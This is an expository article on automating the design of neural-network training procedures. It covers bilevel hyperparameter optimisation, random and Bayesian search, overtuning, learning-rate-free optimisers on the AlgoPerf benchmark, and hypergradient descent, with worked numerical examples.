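# Optimising the Training Procedure: What Automation Decides and What People Still Choose

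## How a training procedure can itself be optimised

Machine learning produces a model by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The training procedure that turns an untrained network into a trained model consists of a measure of error, a mixture of data, a rule for changing the weights, a schedule for that rule and a condition for stopping. People design most of these pieces by hand and tune them by trial and error.

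Researchers have also long tried to automate the design of training procedures. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Current methods can use a search program, a gradient calculation, a second neural network or a language model that edits code and runs experiments. People disagree about whether such automation removes human judgement or only moves it elsewhere.

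### An ordinary training run

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives the example of a program that decides whether a document discusses politics. The program starts with arbitrary weights and a set of documents that people have labelled. Its designers want to minimise the number of wrong answers, but that number changes only when a document's classification changes, so a small change to the weights usually has no effect on it and doesn't show how to improve them. Designers therefore choose a substitute for the computer to minimise, usually settling on one by experiment. This substitute, called a loss, is a smooth function that is large when a prediction is confidently wrong and near zero when it is confidently right.

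The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A training run is a long series of steps, and the learning rate sets the length of each one. Training is very slow if the rate is too small, but if it is too large, the weights overshoot the good values and the loss may grow.

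Low loss on the labelled documents is not enough, because a program that stored every document with its label would make no errors on them but be useless on a new one. Practitioners therefore usually divide the data into three separate parts. They use the training data for the gradient steps, and the validation data to compare several trained candidates, such as runs with different learning rates, and pick one. They keep the test data out of both stages and use them to estimate how the chosen candidate will do on unseen material. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting of the training procedure that ordinary training does not adjust. Other hyperparameters include the length of the run and the strength of any penalty on large weights.

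### Three rules that people designed

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951. At each step it draws one example, or a small random batch, and updates the weights using only the gradient g for that batch: w ← w − α·g, where α is the learning rate. The steps are noisy, but each takes little computation because the amount does not grow with the size of the data set. Bottou and colleagues show SGD far ahead of a method that uses all the data at every step, over the first ten passes through a collection of news stories. They mention that they had to try different learning rates to get this result.

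Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each weight its own step length. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and updates

w ← w − α · m / (√v + ε)

after correcting both averages for having started at zero. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves by about α per step, and one whose gradients keep changing sign moves much less. Multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the step almost unchanged. Kingma and Ba recommend α = 0.001, decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, and ε = 10⁻⁸, as good settings for the problems they tested. A variant called AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, became what *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) calls the de facto standard for pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a large language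 model.

Muon is the main challenger. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, designed it for weights that form a matrix, as most weights inside a language model do. Adam treats such a matrix as a bag of separate numbers. Muon works on the whole matrix, in three operations that *NorMuon* (2025) writes out:

1. M ← μM + G (add the new gradient matrix G to a fading sum of old ones)
2. O ← the nearest matrix to M whose rows or columns are perpendicular and of length one
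3. W ← W − ηO (step, with learning rate η)

The second operation evens out the update so that a few strong directions in M no longer dominate the weak ones. Doing this exactly would require a matrix decomposition that takes a lot of computation, so Muon approximates the result, typically with five rounds of a polynomial formula called Newton–Schulz.

The evidence for Muon now extends to large models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size on language models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and it kept improving as the batches grew, while AdamW did not. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a final training run with Muon and cites earlier work in which Muon performed comparably to AdamW with about half the computation. PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, includes Muon.

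Still, Muon trains only part of a network, and people chose which part. Jordan and colleagues tell users to leave the input embeddings, the output layer and all vector parameters to AdamW, and to retune the learning rate for Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* adds another exception, a type of convolution weight that trained better under AdamW.

### The two-level problem

Trying several learning rates and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss is already an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Write h for the settings of the training procedure, and w∗(h) for the weights that training with h produces. The problem is to

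minimise M(w∗(h)) over the permitted h.

M is the meta-objective, the score used to judge the result of training, such as validation loss at the end of the run. The inner loop is an ordinary training run that computes w∗(h). The outer loop adjusts h based on the results of inner loops, and its search space is the set of permitted values of h. A procedure meant for many problems needs a task distribution, which is a set of training problems, each with a weight. M is then the weighted average score over those problems.

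Mathematicians call this bilevel programming. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, showed that hyperparameter tuning and "learning to learn" are both instances of it. In one of their examples, ridge regression, the inner loop fits a linear model by minimising the training error plus a penalty of λ times the squared size of the weights. The outer loop chooses λ. If it scored λ by the error on the training data, it would always choose λ = 0, because any penalty pulls the model away from the examples it is fitting. A positive λ can score best only on separate validation data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason for separating the data, and adds that the outer loop can also overfit a validation set if it keeps reusing it.

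In the pure form of the problem, w∗(h) is an exact minimum of the training loss. Neural network training rarely reaches one, and if it always reached a single best solution, the learning rate would not affect the result. Franceschi and colleagues replace w∗(h) with the weights that T steps of a specified algorithm produce, so h can include step sizes, momentum and starting points. They prove that solutions of this approximate problem approach those of the original as T grows, provided, among other conditions, that the inner problem has exactly one best solution for every h. Deep networks generally have many, so the theorem offers little assurance for them, and someone still has to choose T.

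### Four kinds of outer loop

Black-box search is the simplest approach. It tries a setting and records the score, using no other information from the run. Grid search and random search choose their trials without regard to earlier results, while Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Franceschi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that random search could handle a few dozen hyperparameters and model-based methods a few hundred. Hospedales and colleagues reserve the term "meta-learning" for methods that optimise an explicit meta-objective end to end, which excludes both, but the two-level formula still covers them.

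Evolution keeps a population of candidate procedures, copies the better ones with random changes and discards the worse ones. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it works as readily on program code as on numbers, and many candidates can train at the same time. However, Hospedales and colleagues point out that the population needed grows rapidly with the number of things to learn.

A meta-gradient is the derivative of M with respect to a setting in h, and it gives the outer loop a direction in which to change that setting. Using meta-gradients, an outer loop can adjust about as many hyperparameters as the network has weights, though computing the derivative through a long training run is difficult.

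The newest kind of outer loop is an agent, a language model that uses tools and runs experiments over many steps without a person directing each one. It reads the training code and earlier results, proposes a change, trains a model with it, and keeps or discards the change according to the score. The search space can be very large, since it may include any program the agent can write and is allowed to run.

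Gradient-based and evolutionary methods can overlap. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary method to estimate the gradient for their outer loop, because calculating it directly took a lot of compute and the result was unstable.

### What "second-order" means

An outer loop is "second-order" in the sense that it optimises an optimiser. In numerical mathematics, the term normally describes methods that use curvature, the second derivatives of the loss, and Bottou and colleagues use it this way. Newton's method is the classic example. On the one-weight loss a·w²/2, the curvature is a, so Newton's method reaches the minimum in a single step with learning rate 1/a. Such a method adjusts weights, so it belongs to the inner loop, and an outer loop might tune it.

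Other names add to the confusion. Adam's average of squared gradients estimates what statisticians call a second moment, but Kingma and Ba class Adam as a first-order method because it uses only first derivatives. Muon uses the Newton–Schulz formula to orthogonalise a matrix, which does not require second derivatives of the loss. In meta-learning, "second-order gradients" are the second derivatives that appear when an outer loop differentiates through gradient steps.

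### A worked example with two tasks

An example simple enough to solve by hand shows what an outer loop decides and what it doesn't. The model has one weight, w, and the loss is a·w²/2, so the gradient is a·w. Training takes a single gradient step from w = 1 with learning rate h, which gives w = 1 − a·h and a loss of a(1 − a·h)²/2.

There are two tasks, a shallow bowl with a = 1 and a steep one with a = 4. Taken alone, each is trivial: h = 1 solves the shallow task exactly and h = 1/4 solves the steep one. No single learning rate solves both. Let p be the share of the shallow task in the average. The meta-objective is

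M(h) = p·(1 − h)²/2 + (1 − p)·4(1 − 4h)²/2

and setting its derivative to zero gives

h = [p + 16(1 − p)] / [p + 64(1 − p)].

With equal shares, the best learning rate is 17/65, or about 0.26, which is close to the best rate for the steep task alone. The steep task starts with four times the loss, and its loss responds far more sharply to h, so it has most of the influence on the average despite the equal shares.

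If the shallow task has 99% of the weight in the average, the optimal learning rate becomes 1.15/1.63, or about 0.71. At that rate, the steep task overshoots from w = 1 to w = −1.82 and its loss more than triples, even though the rate is still the exact optimum of the stated problem.

A third designer might object that raw losses are not comparable, and so divide each by its starting value. Each task's score is then (1 − a·h)², and equal shares give h = 5/17, about 0.29.

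Two further changes are worth trying. Suppose the designer keeps the 99% share but rejects any learning rate that leaves either task worse off than it began. The steep task then requires h ≤ 1/2, and the best permitted value is 1/2 itself. Or suppose the search space contains schedules of two steps instead of one. A step with learning rate 1/4 followed by a step with learning rate 1 brings both losses to zero, and the shares cease to matter at all. (It also doubles the cost of training.)

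| What the designer fixed beforehand | Best learning rate | Final loss, a = 1 (starts at 0.5) | Final loss, a = 4 (starts at 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| 99% share for a = 1 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 6.6 |
| Equal shares, losses divided by starting value | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 99% share for a = 1, neither task may get worse | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Two steps allowed, any shares | 0.25, then 1 | 0 | 0 |

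The optimisation is exact in every row, so a better search could not improve on any of these answers. They differ only because the designer specified different things before the calculation.

Real training problems conflict in the same way, though less neatly. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tried 100 settings of each of four standard training algorithms on eight problems, ranging from speech recognition to translation. Every setting of every algorithm did at least 16.9% worse on some problem than the best setting for that problem. Rescaling the losses is also common practice. When Metz and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as an update rule, they normalised each task's loss using its starting value and the best loss that a baseline optimiser had reached.

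### Where people may still choose

Someone has to choose what M measures, and when. Hospedales and colleagues observe that scoring only the final validation loss favours a good end result, while adding up the loss after every step also favours fast learning. Full training runs take a lot of compute, so designers of outer loops often score candidates after a short stretch of training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that a horizon of 100 steps led to learning rates too small by several orders of magnitude. A small learning rate scores well early because it quickly damps the noise along steep directions of the loss, but it then makes hardly any progress along the shallow ones.

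The task distribution is a second choice, and it is also often constrained by compute. Metz and colleagues wanted an update rule for large modern networks, but training those networks thousands of times would have taken too much compute. They used about 6,000 substitute tasks that each took under a tenth of a second per training step. A procedure can do well on the tasks used to optimise it but fail on new ones. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few tasks.

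People also choose the search space. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) argue that automatic tuning methods turn the problem of finding good settings into the problem of finding a good search space, which comes from "the mysterious well of expert intuition". This may understate how much the methods help, since naming a sensible range for a learning rate is easier than naming the right value. But the range matters more than one might expect, and its effect depends on the outer method and its budget, which people choose too. Dahl and colleagues compared two ranges for AdamW, one entirely inside the other. The wider range could do no worse with unlimited trials, but the narrower one did better on all eight problems when each was given 20 trials.

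The acceptance test is the rule for judging whether the candidate from an outer loop is good enough to keep or use. In the worked example, the rule that neither task may get worse changed the learning rate from 0.71 to 0.5. In practice, the test may be a target error rate or a comparison with an established method. Dahl and colleagues concede that targets "will always be somewhat arbitrary". They worry more about comparisons, because researchers who propose a new training method also control how well they tune the old one.

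The last step is deciding whether to use the result, and a good score is not enough to settle that. Dahl and colleagues cite a list of well over a hundred proposed training methods, most published within seven years. Each came with a claim of significant benefits, but the vast majority of people who train neural networks have never used any of them.

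## Hyperparameter tuning, and training algorithms meant to need none

Most people who train neural networks keep a familiar update rule and adjust its hyperparameters. This is the most common kind of outer loop, and people still do much of it by hand. Researchers have tried to automate it with search programs and, more recently, with training algorithms whose settings are meant to work on a new problem without adjustment.

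### Searching for good settings

In grid search, the user lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program trains a model with every combination. With five values each, two hyperparameters require 25 training runs and six require 15,625. The user has to supply only these lists, but they determine the range and spacing of the search.

Random search draws each setting at random from ranges that the user supplies, for as many trials as the computing budget allows. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why this usually works better than a grid. Suppose the result depends heavily on the learning rate and hardly at all on momentum. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine runs, because it repeats each one with every momentum value, while nine random draws test nine. On most of the data sets that Bergstra and Bengio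 analysed, only a few hyperparameters really mattered, but these varied from one data set to the next, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

In experiments with neural networks, random search found models at least as good as those from an earlier grid search, in a small fraction of the computing time. Deep belief networks, an older type of model, were a harder test because researchers had already tuned them carefully with a mixture of grids and manual adjustment. Random search over the same 32 hyperparameters matched the earlier tuning on four of seven data sets and beat it on one.

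If a fraction f of the search space gives good results, then n independent random trials include at least one good setting with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 5%, 60 trials include one about 95% of the time, however many hyperparameters there are. But f depends on the ranges the user picked.

Dahl and colleagues compared a narrow and a wide search space for AdamW. The narrow one covers learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decay (the shrinking of the weights at each step) from 0.02 to 0.5. The wide one covers learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02 and weight decay from 0.000005 to 2. Both use logarithmic scales, so a draw from the wide space has roughly a one-in-ten chance of landing inside both narrow ranges. In twenty trials, about two draws from the wide space would land there, compared with all twenty from the narrow space, which helps to explain why the narrow space did better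 on all eight problems at that budget. This is why Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that automatic tuning still needs someone to find a good search space. Dahl and colleagues complain that the deep learning literature contains "shockingly little research" on how to design one.

Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model, called a surrogate model, to predict the score of any untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to rate how worthwhile each trial would be, and the program runs the trial with the highest rating. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) used a popular acquisition function called expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, counting any worse result as zero. Suppose the lowest loss so far is 0.30. One candidate will almost certainly reach 0.29, so its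 expected improvement is 0.01. Another is equally likely to reach 0.20 or 0.44. Its average loss, 0.32, is worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is 0.05, so the program tries it first.

This takes more setting up than random search. The user needs a search space, an acquisition function and a surrogate model, and the surrogate has hyperparameters of its own. (Some newer systems ask a language model for the next trial instead.)

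Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes hyperparameters during training instead of between runs. It trains a group of models in parallel, each with different hyperparameters. At intervals, it replaces the weakest models with copies of the strongest, including their hyperparameters, and then makes small random changes to the copied hyperparameters. The best final model has therefore trained under a changing schedule, which a search over fixed values could not have produced. The user chooses the size of the group, the starting ranges, the size of the random changes, the score used to rank models and the interval between copies. If the interval is too short, the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described can return, because the program keeps whichever settings look best at the moment.

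### Why many people still tune by hand

Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 machine learning practitioners and surveyed 71 for *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*. More survey participants had used manual tuning than any other method. Bayesian optimisation came next, ahead of grid search and random search.

Nearly all of them wanted better models, but 69% also wanted to understand their models better, and most of the reasons for tuning by hand were related to this second goal. Interviewees described changing one setting, watching the effect and revising their ideas about the model. One preferred manual tuning because the model's output had to behave smoothly, which was hard to express as a score. Others thought they could predict the effect of a setting well enough to avoid some compute-heavy runs. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*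 partly supports this view, describing people as very efficient when only a few trials are possible.

Other reasons for choosing a tuning method had little to do with the quality of the search. Two academics used grid search because they would have had to explain Bayesian optimisation to their readers. Another scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. One interviewee cared most about having an online dashboard to manage the runs, and would have turned down a highly optimised search tool without one.

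The sample is small, only 31 people finished the whole questionnaire, and the success rates are self-reported. Participants saw little difference between methods in how well they improved a model, which is therefore only weak evidence that the methods were equally good. Hasebrook and colleagues cite benchmark results in which Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials than grid or random search. They found no hard evidence that manual tuning outperforms Bayesian optimisation, though they admit that manual tuning is difficult to evaluate because people can't fully explain what they do.

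### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

A large language model may take weeks to train on thousands of chips, so its developers can't train it 20 times to find a good learning rate. They can tune a small model and use its settings for the large one, but the best learning rate normally changes with model size.

Greg Yang and colleagues developed a method called μP (maximal update parametrisation) that corrects for this. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate, α. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the unit's output changes by an amount proportional to n·α. If the layer is sixteen times wider, the same learning rate changes the output about sixteen times as much, and training may become unstable.

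μP therefore divides the learning rate for hidden matrices by the width, which keeps n·α constant. It also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer. A learning rate of 0.004 at a width of 256 becomes 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. Someone still has to search for the 0.004, and to decide how small the trial model can be before it stops resembling the large one.

The theory behind μP is about width and gives no general rule for carrying settings over to a different kind of data or model. Dahl and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict when good settings would transfer. They had found it "surprisingly difficult" to create variants of their eight problems, for example by changing the number of layers, that would need different settings but still train well.

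### How tuning can mislead

A hyperparameter search can find the best validation score in its search space and still leave the user worse off. Validation scores depend partly on chance because they are measured on a limited number of examples. The more settings a program tries, the more likely it is that the best score is due to chance.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens by comparing the setting a search finally chose with those that had led earlier in the same search. Suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final choice has 16%. The search has lost one of the five percentage points it had gained, a relative overtuning of 0.2. If the final choice had an error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the user would have done better not to tune at all.

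Schneider and colleagues reanalysed records from seven earlier studies. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, and in 70% relative overtuning was below 0.1. In about 10%, however, the chosen setting did worse than the default or the first one tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning could hardly have improved the test score. One study showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their searches. The researchers are most concerned about small data sets, where validation scores are noisiest.

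Tuning can also decide which of two training methods looks better. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known experiment with an image classifier. When they tried a grid of learning rates for each optimiser and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD beat Adam. When they also tuned ε, the constant in the denominator of Adam's update, the two did equally well. Significance tests could not have resolved this disagreement, because they measure variation between runs and the disagreement came from the choice of grid.

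When ε is very large, Adam is nearly the same as SGD with momentum, a version of SGD that follows a running average of the gradients. In a follow-up experiment, Cooper and colleagues searched values of ε from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², against a usual default of 10⁻⁸. At those values √v hardly matters, so Adam's update, α·m/(√v + ε), is practically α·m/ε. This is the update for SGD with momentum at a learning rate of α/ε. If a search includes such values and runs enough trials, Adam is very unlikely to do worse than SGD with momentum. It is arguable whether Adam with such a large ε should still count as Adam.

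Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard for such comparisons. They imagine a demon who picks the search ranges in order to fool a researcher. Let p be a conclusion such as "SGD beats Adam". A procedure is safe for a computing budget t if

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p),

where B means that the researcher draws the conclusion and ◇ₜ means that the demon can reliably bring this about within time t. In other words, the demon must not be able to produce both p and its opposite. Their defence is to split a large random search into groups and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this works with enough groups, as long as there is a limit on how much the permitted search ranges can differ.

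Cooper and colleagues then tested a looser version, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the runs and takes a majority vote. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher would reject the claim with a threshold of 75% but conclude nothing with a threshold of 80%. People therefore have to choose the threshold and the permitted ranges. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and write that what is reasonable "is ultimately a function of what the ML community accepts".

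### Removing the learning rate

AlgoPerf, the benchmark that Dahl and colleagues designed, treats the tuning method as part of the training algorithm. Each workload consists of a fixed data set, model and loss, with a target score on validation data. Entrants compete to reach the targets quickly on identical hardware. On one track, they supply a search space and the organisers run a limited number of trials from it. On the self-tuning track, the algorithm must use one configuration for every workload, and any tuning it does during the run counts towards its time. The rules also allow learned optimisers, whose designers must disclose what they trained them on.

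The organisers score an entry by the share of workloads on which it reached the target within a given multiple of the fastest entry's time, averaged over multiples from one to four. An entry that was fastest on every workload would score 1, and a workload on which an entry missed the target adds nothing to its score.

The choice of search space still affects which method scores better. Dahl and colleagues compared AdamW with NadamW, a close relative with a different form of momentum. When the search included momentum, NadamW scored 0.85 and AdamW 0.60. With momentum fixed at its usual value, both scored about 0.60. AdamW's score rose to 0.73 when its trials came from a list of settings that had already done well. A researcher could make either method look better by choosing which two of these results to compare.

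Kasimbeg and colleagues used the self-tuning track to test algorithms that promise to remove the most important hyperparameter, the learning rate. Several of these start from a result about simple, bowl-shaped losses. Suppose that a run has K steps, that no gradient is larger than G, and that the starting weights are a distance D from the best ones. The best constant learning rate is then

D / (G√K).

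Older methods could estimate G from past gradients. D is harder to estimate, since nobody knows where the best weights are before training. An algorithm called DoG uses the greatest distance the weights have moved so far in place of D. Prodigy keeps an estimate of D that can only rise during training, and combines it with Adam. Mechanic, which comes from a related theory, wraps an existing optimiser and rescales its updates.

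Kasimbeg and colleagues ran these learning-rate-free methods and several related ones on eight workloads, using default settings from the published papers and code. Only one algorithm reached a target, and it did so on a single workload. Prodigy scored 0.57 on a translation test where NadamW scored 30.07. However, the comparison favoured AdamW and NadamW, because their settings came from a search over these same workloads, while the learning-rate-free methods had no weight decay and no added schedule.

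The researchers then prepared the learning-rate-free methods in the same way, a step they call calibration. They drew 200 random configurations of momentum, weight decay and other protections against overfitting, and warm-up (an initial period in which the learning rate rises). They ran every configuration on all eight workloads and ranked the configurations by average time to target. They then reran the top three with five random seeds each and kept the one with the highest AlgoPerf score. Calibration is therefore an outer loop with the eight workloads as its task distribution and training speed as its meta-objective.

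Calibration helped a great deal, but only for some methods. In a first search of five methods, only Prodigy and Mechanic had any configuration that reached more than two targets. After full calibration, Prodigy reached five and scored 0.477, and Mechanic reached four and scored 0.469. NadamW scored 0.480 and AdamW 0.498. These two older methods had one more hyperparameter to search in the same number of trials, so removing the learning rate should have given Prodigy and Mechanic an advantage, but neither scored higher than NadamW or AdamW.

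Kasimbeg and colleagues argue that an algorithm might as well have no hyperparameters if someone could tune it once on a small problem and reuse the settings everywhere. Their experiment could not show that any of these settings would work on other workloads, because they calibrated and scored the methods on the same eight.

### Choosing when training ends

The formula for the best learning rate also contains K, the number of steps, so even in this simple theory someone has to decide in advance how long to train. In practice, the length of the run matters too, because most training runs lower the rate towards zero. A high rate makes fast progress, but the noise in each batch keeps disturbing the weights, and lowering the rate lets them settle. If the rate falls too early, the weights settle before they have got far enough, and if it falls too late, the run wastes time.

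Prodigy and Mechanic set the overall size of the learning rate but not this rise and fall. In the calibrated runs, the rate at step t was f(t/T) times the algorithm's own estimate, where f is a fixed curve that reaches zero at step T, the training horizon. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried horizons of 33%, 50% and 66% of the maximum length that AlgoPerf allows. AdamW's best scores at these horizons were 0.498, 0.242 and 0.276. People with a new problem have no such maximum, which the researchers call perhaps the biggest difference between their experiment and ordinary practice.

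Dahl and colleagues showed how a horizon can distort a comparison. They trained an image classifier with the same AdamW settings and two schedules, one 25% longer than the other. The median error was 22.7% with the shorter schedule and 22.6% with the longer one. Someone who compared a new method on the short schedule with an old one on the long schedule would see a large gain in speed that the new method did not cause.

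Schedule-Free AdamW does not need the length of training to be set in advance. It keeps a fast-moving set of weights, z, and a running average of them, x, which becomes the finished model. It computes gradients at a point between the two, y = (1 − β)x + βz. Averaging smooths out much of the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise have to remove, so the user can stop at any time. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track of AlgoPerf's first competition, and Kasimbeg and colleagues used its times from that competition to estimate how it would have ranked against their calibrated methods.

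| Method | Targets reached (of 8) | Score without Schedule-Free AdamW | Score with it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 7 | – | 0.860 |
| AdamW | 4 | 0.498 | 0.478 |
| NadamW | 5 | 0.480 | 0.442 |
| Prodigy | 5 | 0.477 | 0.443 |
| Mechanic | 4 | 0.469 | 0.409 |

The estimate is rough because the times came from different hardware, but the gap is large. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that removing the schedule may matter as much as removing the learning rate. The table also shows that Prodigy's deficit against NadamW means little. AlgoPerf scores are relative to the fastest entry, and adding one more competitor put Prodigy ahead by 0.001, although neither method's training had changed.

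### One setting for nine workloads

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from the self-tuning track, with 13 entries and a language model added as a ninth workload. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again but reached only six of the nine targets.

The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. But its settings phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, and the workloads last between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry, which did use the slow average, came twelfth.

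Most of the "self-tuning" entries do little tuning and rely on fixed defaults found by earlier experiments, which the rules permit. To measure how much performance fixed settings lose, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four algorithms. They compared the best single configuration with the best one for each workload, using a score based on training speed. With one configuration for all workloads, NadamW kept 65.5% of its performance, Muon 47.0% and AdEMAMix 41.5%. Muon was the fastest of the four when tuned separately for each workload, but NadamW was slightly ahead of it with a single configuration. The better choice between them therefore depends on how much tuning the user is willing to do.

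The ranking also depends on how hard the targets are. The best Muon entry came sixth on the official leaderboard, but it often only just missed its targets. When the researchers made every target 12% easier, it came first.

Dahl and colleagues based the original targets on what four standard algorithms achieved when tuned over hundreds of trials. They wanted a procedure that anyone could apply mechanically to a new workload. But they had to build the search spaces by trial and error, and in several cases changed them after looking at published results on similar problems. They write that they tried to minimise human judgement but were "unable to remove it entirely".

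## Using gradients to tune gradient descent

A meta-gradient shows whether to raise or lower a setting, which a search program's score does not. The simplest meta-gradient uses numbers that training already computes, so an outer loop can adjust the learning rate at every step of a single run.

### Deriving the rule

An SGD step moves the weights from w to w′ = w − αg, where g is the gradient at w. Let g′ be the gradient at w′. Raising α slightly moves w′ in the direction −g, so by the chain rule the loss L at w′ changes at the rate

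dL(w′)/dα = g′·(−g) = −g′·g.

The product g′·g multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, which means that a slightly longer step would have lowered the loss further. It is negative when the step overshot. Gradient descent on α therefore gives

α ← α + κ(g′·g),

where κ is a new setting, in effect a learning rate for the learning rate.

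For the loss w²/2, the gradient is w and the best learning rate is 1. Starting from w = 1 with α = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.9 and the product of the old and new gradients is 0.9, so with κ = 0.1 the learning rate rises to 0.19. If α starts at 1.5, the weight overshoots to −0.5, the product is −0.5, and α falls to 1.45.

Luís Almeida and colleagues published the idea in 1999. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, revived it and applied it to SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam. It needs little extra computation and only one extra copy of the gradient in memory. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) later gave a rigorous account of when it converges. The rule also works for settings other than learning rates. *FedMOA* (2026) uses it to balance several rewards while training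 language models on separate devices, and *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (2026) uses it to decide how much each participant's model should count in a shared average. (Reinforcement learning has meta-gradient methods of its own, including the one behind DiscoRL.)

No value of κ suits every problem. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change which weights are best, but to reproduce the same run, α must be ten times smaller and κ a thousand times smaller.

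### Stacking optimisers

The same method can tune κ. If p is the product g′·g at one step and p′ is the product at the next, the derivative of the following loss with respect to κ is −p′p. So κ should rise when p and p′ have the same sign, which means α needs to keep moving in the same direction. This update needs its own step size, which another level could tune, but however many levels are added, someone has to set the step size at the top.

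Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022) built stacks of this kind in *Gradient Descent*. Earlier researchers had worked out the derivative by hand for each optimiser, which is easy for SGD but tedious for Adam. Chandra and colleagues used automatic differentiation, a standard technique that records each operation in a calculation and then applies the chain rule backwards. Training code normally cuts off this record after every weight update. Chandra and colleagues kept the link from the learning rate, α, to the newest weights, so the usual backward pass also produced the derivative for α. The same change works for other settings, such as Adam's decay rates, though they had to add a function to keep those rates between 0 and 1.

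Their first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with one hidden layer. They used four optimisers, including Adam's predecessors AdaGrad and RMSprop, to adjust SGD's learning rate, starting from 0.01. For each run, they then trained a new network with plain SGD, fixed at the run's final rate.

| Optimiser adjusting the learning rate | Test error | Final learning rate | Test error of plain SGD at that rate |
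|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.99% | 0.01 | – |
| SGD | 4.81% | 0.077 | 5.44% |
| AdaGrad | 4.85% | 0.084 | 5.17% |
| Adam | 4.86% | 0.454 | 2.80% |
| RMSprop | 4.52% | 0.592 | 2.52% |

All four runs nearly halved the error, but they started from a poor learning rate, and their final rates differed by a factor of almost eight. Plain SGD fixed at the highest of these rates did much better than any of the runs that tuned the rate during training. The choice of upper optimiser therefore mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to reuse the learned rate.

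In a larger test, Chandra and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-20 starting from nine combinations of learning rate and momentum, most of them deliberately bad. Adding an upper optimiser matched or improved the final accuracy in every case. It usually did as well as the good settings, except when learning rate and momentum both started too high or both too low. In another experiment, the upper optimiser matched the final loss of a well-known hand-designed schedule and learned a similar pattern of decreases.

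They also trained a small language model on Tolstoy and measured its perplexity (lower is better). With an expert's learning rate, the model reached 5.27 without the upper optimiser and 5.41 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the rate started twenty times too low, the upper optimiser improved perplexity from 8.71 to 6.51, still clearly worse than the expert's result.

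### How the height of the stack matters

In an earlier version of the paper, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) measured how much the starting values matter as the stack grows. They trained the MNIST network for one pass through the data, giving every level of the stack the same starting value. Sensitivity to this value fell by roughly a factor of ten with each added level, until the improvement tapered off after five or six. The added levels helped only when the value was too small, and above 100, stacks of every height performed poorly.

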